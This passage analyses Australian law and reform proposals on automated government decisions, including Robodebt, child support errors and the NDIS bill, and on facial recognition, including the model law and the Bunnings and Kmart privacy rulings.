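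HTI asks for more from government, whose decisions can leave people without an income or a visa. Sacher and Santow would require agencies to notify people when automation plays a material part in an administrative decision about them, and to tell them how to challenge it. Anyone whose rights were significantly affected would also receive a plain-language explanation of the decision's legal and factual basis, without having to ask.

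Two federal statutes already give people a right to reasons for many government decisions, a right that the loan applicant does not have against a private lender. Automation has made this right less certain. In *Pintarich*, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the tax office, and a majority of the Full Federal Court held that it was not a "decision" because no official had engaged in a mental process of deliberation. On that reasoning, courts can review less of what an agency does as it automates more of its work. Sacher and Santow want legislation to provide that automation does not count against something being a decision, and that a right to reasons applies however the agency made the decision.

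They would add a right to a technical explanation that an expert could check. A pensioner might learn from plain-language reasons that her income was too high, and from the technical explanation that the program had counted the same payment twice. The duty to notify and both kinds of explanation come from the 2021 report's recommendations on AI-informed decisions.

Automation is supposed to save money, but explaining its decisions costs money. A program that applies fixed rules can list its steps cheaply, but a machine-learning system may not be able to justify a particular result. Sacher and Santow quote the legal scholar Terry Carney, who observed that designers usually aim to explain how a system works, which is different from giving reasons in an individual case. They argue that government should not use AI for administrative decisions unless the system, or an official using it, can explain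 the outcome. This rule could exclude a system that makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

### Robodebt and published rules

HTI's main evidence is Robodebt. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported to the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including those when she had no income and was properly receiving benefits. The agency then left her to prove that she did not owe the money, without telling her how it had calculated the debt.

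The scheme affected half a million people. In a June 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney, Santow and Sacher put the cost of addressing it at about A$2 billion, more than the scheme was meant to save. The tribunal responsible for appeals reviewed only five in every 10,000 debts. People have many reasons not to appeal, including the difficulty of disputing a calculation they have never seen.

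The tribunal overturned a number of debts raised under Robodebt, yet the scheme continued until a challenge reached the Federal Court years later, so explaining each debt would not have been enough to stop it. For faults that affect everyone, Sacher and Santow propose a central public register of automated systems. It would list each system's purpose, the types of personal data it uses, a risk assessment or summary, and the results of audits and tests. The United Kingdom already has a mandatory register for government departments. HTI also proposes that agencies publish the rules and algorithms where possible, as the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended.

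Agencies argue that people will game rules they can read. This is a real risk in fraud detection, where publishing the warning signs would teach fraudsters to avoid them. But it is a poor reason to hide how an agency calculates a debt, because knowing the correct calculation doesn't help anyone cheat. Sacher and Santow accept some secrecy, but they want agencies to record their reasons for it, support those reasons with evidence and let oversight bodies question them. Agencies would still disclose that the system exists, what it is for and how it performed in tests.

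Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because private companies develop or help to develop most government systems. Academics whom Sacher and Santow cite say that agencies interpret the trade-secret exemption in freedom of information law broadly. HTI proposes writing transparency into procurement rules. The government has more leverage than a loan applicant because it can refuse to buy a system whose vendor won't explain it.

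Publication may still change little if officials don't want to listen. Critics had publicly identified Robodebt's averaging by 2017, but the government kept using it until 2019. Carney argues that the reforms adopted or considered since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm.

### Telling people about mistakes

Agencies sometimes discover errors that the people affected don't know about. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that computer systems at Services Australia had caused errors in up to 47,488 child support assessments. Sacher and Santow recount that the agency at first planned to notify only two-thirds of those affected. It would review an assessment if a customer questioned it, but customers were unlikely to question an error they hadn't heard about. The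 Ombudsman rejected this approach as unfair.

HTI wants a legal duty to notify people of such errors, and a rule that people are not responsible for errors that an automated system materially caused. The 47,488 figure is an upper limit and does not measure how much money anyone lost, but the case for notice does not depend on the size of the losses. The agency already knew its systems had made mistakes and which group they affected, so telling everyone would have taken much less effort than parents would need to find the errors themselves.

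### The disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with disability. In 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth in the scheme's cost. Public debate was mostly about cuts to services, but the bill would also let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs for decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement.

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, believed a power this broad was unprecedented in Australian law. They did not object in principle to a program checking whether a database lists someone as a citizen. Deciding whether a person is at risk of poverty is different, because it requires someone to weigh individual circumstances. They wanted the bill to leave such judgements to people unless automating them would clearly benefit the person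 affected.

The bill required the agency to tell people when it had automated an action affecting them, which is more than the loan applicant gets from APP 1.7. But the bill did not require the agency to explain the legal and factual basis of the decision or to notify people of errors, so a participant could learn that a computer had reduced her funding without learning why. The notice duty also did not cover automation that the agency thought needed no special legal authority.

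A new assessment tool, I-CAN version 6, shows why the definition of automation matters. According to the submission, staff would interview a person and the tool would generate a funding plan. Staff could not change the plan, only request a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues called it "the very definition" of one, since a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. They are right, because I-CAN staff would have even less power than the lender's employee, who could refuse to sign.

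Notice is also of limited use if people have no effective way to challenge a decision. The bill allowed only the chief executive to replace an automated decision, and did not require her or him to consider every request. Brennan and colleagues pointed out that the Administrative Review Tribunal had changed the agency's decision in 73 per cent of NDIS cases in 2024–25. People had chosen to contest these decisions, so the figure is a poor guide to automated decisions in general, but it is a good reason to keep appeals open.

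*NDIS reforms set to become law* (SBS News, 2026) reported on 17 August that the Senate was expected to pass the bill that week with support from the Coalition, the main opposition. Parliament had passed the new laws by 27 August, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026).

Australia has no general law on automated decisions by government. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024 but had published no outcome by the end of May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues. By 2024, federal statutes contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, with inconsistent safeguards and often none. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the independent MP Kate Chaney has introduced a bill to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services. The government has not committed to such safeguards, and private members'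 bills seldom pass without its support.

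## Facial recognition and biometric information

Someone who applies for a loan or a pension knows that a decision is coming, but a shopper may never find out that a camera has compared her face with a list of known offenders, unless the software mistakes her for one of them.

Facial recognition technology (FRT) can do three things. Verification compares one face with one record to check that a person is who she claims to be, as when a phone unlocks or an airport gate reads a passport. Identification compares a face with many records to find out who someone is. Analysis infers something about a person from her face, such as her age, health or mood, and may not involve identifying her. Analysis has the weakest scientific basis of the three. Some researchers have even claimed that software can detect sexual orientation from a photograph.

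### Why sensitive status is not enough

The Privacy Act already treats biometric information as sensitive when an organisation uses it for automated verification or identification, so the organisation generally needs consent to collect it. HTI objects that this protection depends on the organisation asking for consent. Farthing and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that faces are public, and a camera can capture a person's face without their awareness, "let alone consent".

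Clearview AI, an American company, built a database of more than three billion images, many copied from social media, and let police forces search it. In 2021 Australia's Information Commissioner found that Clearview had not obtained people's consent, and ordered it to stop the practices that breached their privacy. She separately found that the Australian Federal Police should have completed a privacy impact assessment, a written study of a project's privacy risks, before using the service. The Privacy Act therefore applied to secret collection, but the Commissioner ruled only after Clearview had collected the images and the police had searched them.

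The Privacy Act has other gaps. Federal police may collect sensitive information without consent if it is reasonably necessary for their work. A screen that estimates the mood of passers-by without identifying anyone may not be using "biometric information" as the Act defines it. The Act's general exemptions also apply to facial recognition.

### The model law

In *Facial recognition technology*, Davis, Perry and Santow (2022) outlined a statute to close these gaps. It would bind anyone who develops or uses FRT in Australia, including small businesses and political parties, and would treat all data drawn from faces as sensitive. Before using a system, its developer or user would complete a facial recognition impact assessment, rating the danger to human rights as moderate, significant or extreme on each of five factors.

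The table applies the factors to a bank that lets customers log in with facial recognition and a shop that scans everyone who enters to find known offenders. The ratings for place, function and consent are the minimum levels that Davis and colleagues suggest. The other two ratings depend more on the facts.

| Factor | Bank login | Shop scanning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Moderate: online | Extreme: open to the public |
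| Function | Moderate: verification | Significant: identification |
| Accuracy | Depends on testing | Depends on testing, including in the shop's own conditions |
| Role in decisions | Probably moderate: a password still works | Significant: staff may turn a person away |
| Consent | Moderate: customers can decline | Significant: a sign at the door is not a real choice |

The law would presume that a system's overall risk matches its worst rating. If every factor is moderate, the risk is "base-level". One significant rating makes it "elevated", and one extreme rating makes it "high". The bank's login is therefore base-level if it performs well in tests, and the shop's system is high-risk because of where it operates.

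The risk rating depends on how the software is used. If a welfare agency adopted the bank's login and gave people no other way to access their payments, the consent risk would be rated extreme and the system high-risk.

Accuracy matters more when a system scans crowds. According to Davis and colleagues, the best algorithms had error rates as low as 0.1 per cent in laboratory tests, but error rates exceeded 20 per cent with poor images. False matches were more common for women and people of colour. About a million people pass through Sydney Airport in a week, so a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 10,000 wrong results. In a shop, where hardly anyone is on the watchlist, most errors would be false alarms about innocent customers.

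### Who completes the assessment and who checks it

The assessment has two steps. In the first, the developer or user states what the system is for, whom it will affect and how risky it is, and declares that they reasonably believe it is lawful. This includes considering whether any limit on human rights is necessary and proportionate, or whether a less intrusive method would work. Davis and colleagues give the example of a school that wants to mark the roll with cameras, when a teacher could call out names. The second step covers the system's technical limits, its test results for different demographic groups, and what the organisation has done about any problems.

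Developers would have to complete both steps, as would organisations that use elevated-risk or high-risk systems. The bank could rely on the developer's assessment if it registered that it was doing so and kept to the conditions. It would still have to tell customers about the technology, get their consent and offer an alternative on similar terms. A person sorting family photographs at home would not have to register anything.

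A regulator, most likely the OAIC, would publish the assessments in an online register. The regulator could audit them and replace any rating it thought was wrong, and people affected could complain. But it would not approve each assessment in advance, because Davis and colleagues expected there would be too many to do so.

The scheme has a weakness because the presumption about overall risk is rebuttable. A retailer could argue that its safeguards reduce the risk from high to elevated, rate itself accordingly and start scanning without the regulator's permission. It would owe customers a duty of care and human review of important decisions, but if its rating was wrong, the regulator could correct it only after someone noticed.

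### The ban and its exceptions

The model law would prohibit high-risk systems, with three exceptions. One would let a regulator authorise a use that was justified under international human rights law, such as an app that reads facial expressions for a blind person. Another would let academics do research with ethics approval, supervised by a body such as a public university, if the system made no significant decisions about the people involved.

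The third exception, for police and security agencies, has the most conditions. The regulator would have to approve their assessments before they used any system. They could use high-risk systems only to investigate serious crimes, identify the dead or, in limited cases, find missing people. To scan members of the public live or routinely, they would need a "face warrant" from a judge or similar independent authority. A match could not be the only evidence of someone's identity in a criminal case.

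A British case shows why the warrant matters. South Wales Police had scanned crowds in Cardiff, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against the force, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Private watchlists raise the same problem. In 2022 the owner of Madison Square Garden in New York used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it.

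Under the model law, shops could not use the policing exception. A retailer that wanted to scan for thieves would have to ask the regulator for authorisation, and Davis and colleagues did not explain how this would fit with their rule on consent. A shop cannot let known offenders opt out of a system designed to find them. The law waives consent in "a rare set of circumstances", but its examples are policing and national security.

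### Bunnings and Kmart

Two retailers have since tested the existing law on these questions. From November 2018 to November 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition technology in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales. Whenever someone entered, the system converted their face into a set of numbers and compared it with a database of repeat offenders and others Bunnings considered a threat. If there was no match, it deleted the data in an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

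Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against Bunnings in October 2024. She found that it had collected sensitive information without consent, probably from hundreds of thousands of people, and had not properly notified them, according to OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*. She also found its privacy policy and internal procedures inadequate. She accepted that Bunnings meant well but called the technology "the most intrusive option".

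Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders government decisions. The Tribunal overturned the finding on consent in a decision that Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* dates to 4 February 2026. The Act lets an organisation collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with unlawful activity affecting its business, or to prevent a serious threat to someone's health or safety. The Tribunal accepted that Bunnings held such a belief.

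The Tribunal and the Commissioner used the same three criteria: whether the system was suitable, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the intrusion was proportionate. They disagreed about how these applied to Bunnings. Its stores are large, have several entrances, and sell axes and screwdrivers that customers could use as weapons. The Tribunal had to decide only whether Bunnings could reasonably think facial recognition technology was necessary, not whether it was objectively necessary.

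Bunnings argued that it had not really "collected" the facial images of people who did not match, because it deleted them so quickly. The Tribunal rejected this because the company needed those images, however briefly, to make the comparison. But the Tribunal counted the speed of deletion in Bunnings' favour when it considered proportionality.

The Tribunal upheld the remaining findings that Bunnings had breached the principles on notice, privacy policies and internal procedures. Bunnings breached the last of these because it had not carried out a formal, documented assessment of the risks. It had argued that disclosing the system in its policies would tip off offenders, but the Tribunal thought a warning might deter them.

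The Kmart case concerned refund fraud. Kmart used FRT in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022, and iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that it collected the biometric information of everyone who entered. Kmart relied on the same exception for unlawful activity. SBS News' *Unlawful* reports that Kind rejected this defence in August 2025 after considering the value of the fraud, the system's "limited effectiveness" and the effect on customers' privacy. She also found that Kmart had less intrusive ways to address the fraud. She ordered an apology, but the OAIC did not seek a financial penalty, according to CHOICE's *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*.

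Kmart's appeal is still before the Tribunal, with hearings due in early 2027. The Bunnings ruling does not settle it, because Kind had already asked what Kmart could reasonably have believed, and refund fraud is a weaker reason than violence to scan every customer.

### What the government took up

The Human Rights Law Centre was an early supporter of the model law and called for urgent regulation, as Feyder (2022) reported in *New laws needed to address facial recognition technology*. One of the Centre's lawyers had advised on the project, so its endorsement was not wholly independent. A better sign came from the Review Report, which agreed that biometric technologies pose a high risk to privacy and included a commitment to consider the model law.

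The Review Report also proposed that the small-business exemption should not cover FRT. Farthing and colleagues urged the government to make that change immediately, while it consulted on the exemption as a whole. They also wanted the OAIC to run a public database of every PIA for a high-risk activity, whereas the Review Report proposed that organisations publish these PIAs only if the OAIC asked.

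Government agencies already had to complete privacy impact assessments for high-risk projects. In September 2023 the government said it would extend this duty to private organisations, and Human Technology Institute's *Reform to Australia's privacy laws takes a step forward* welcomed this as a proposal from the model law. The 2024 Act did not include it. The Tribunal has since partly made up for the omission by holding that Bunnings should have formally assessed the risks, but its ruling does not require a company to publish the result.

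The 2026 draft Bill would change how biometric information is regulated mainly through its general rules on consent and fair handling. The effect on shops depends largely on whether the final law keeps the exception that Bunnings used, and whether that exception also excuses them from the fair and reasonable test. Small businesses would remain exempt, so the Bill does not include the immediate change HTI asked for in 2023.

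Another problem is that the draft's exception for publicly available documents could help a company like Clearview, which collects photographs that anyone can see. The exception arguably doesn't cover face templates, because Clearview makes those itself and the draft treats deriving new information as a form of collection.

In August 2026 Santow warned that AI-powered smart glasses "record sensitive information about the people they interact with". They are harder to regulate through the Privacy Act because it generally doesn't bind individuals in their private lives. The Act may cover the company that receives a recording but not the wearer who made it. The model law would cover a wearer who used the glasses to identify strangers in the street, which would almost certainly be a high-risk use. It would not cover glasses that only recorded video, because that is not facial recognition.

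After the draft came out, the Human Technology Institute said the law still failed to make clear how organisations should and should not use FRT, and that police, employers and businesses were "largely left to make up their own minds". That is slightly overstated for retailers, who now have the Tribunal's three criteria and updated OAIC guidance. But a retailer still makes the first judgement about its own system, and the Tribunal ruled more than seven years after the first Bunnings scan.

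### Staff safety and calls for a ban

Retailers say they need FRT to protect their workers. Kmart said that escalating theft often came with violence or antisocial behaviour towards staff and customers. Rob Scott, the head of Wesfarmers, which owns both chains, put retail losses at "hundreds of millions of dollars a year", as The Nightly's *Kmart looking to appeal watchdog's privacy breach ruling* reports. Safety is a stronger argument than financial losses, because shop assistants have a right to be safe at work and may not recognise someone who attacked a colleague in another branch.

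HTI responds that a shop can seek authorisation and accept conditions. That would let a regulator examine the evidence before any scanning began. The evidence needs examining because the Tribunal relied partly on the large number of matches and alerts from the Bunnings system. These show that the system found people on the list, but not that assaults fell.

Other critics would prefer a ban. San Francisco has prohibited its police and other city departments from using FRT without special approval, and civil liberties campaigners in Washington State argued for a moratorium instead of what they considered weak regulation. Davis and colleagues replied that a partial ban leaves other uses unregulated, while a complete ban would stop blind people from using the technology to recognise people nearby. Microsoft, which sells FRT, had donated to a university programme that supported the project, and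 a Microsoft executive sat on the advisory group. These ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, though they do not disprove it.

Santow's emphasis has changed. His 2021 report, *Human Rights and Technology*, called for a moratorium on high-stakes uses until Parliament passed safeguards. The model law does not repeat that call, although Parliament had still not passed those safeguards. The two positions are compatible because the moratorium was meant to be temporary, but repeating the call would have made clear what police and shops should do in the meantime.

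### One law for one technology

A statute specific to facial recognition also fits poorly with Santow's general preference for technology-neutral law. Kind has stressed that the Privacy Act is technology-neutral, and the Bunnings case partly supports her, because the Act was drafted without facial recognition in mind but could still apply to data that existed for four milliseconds.

The model law does not discuss this tension. HTI comes closest to addressing it in its 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, where it accepted AI-specific rules if technology-neutral ones were unlikely to work. FRT arguably meets that condition, because rules based on notice and consent work badly when a camera can identify people from a distance. But the same is true of software that recognises people by their voice or walk. Davis and colleagues recognised this and urged lawmakers to adapt the model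 law's principles to other remote biometric technologies. They also suggested putting the new rules in a division of the Privacy Act. If Parliament wrote that division to cover remote biometrics in general, a shop could not avoid it by replacing its face scanner with one that tracked how customers walked.
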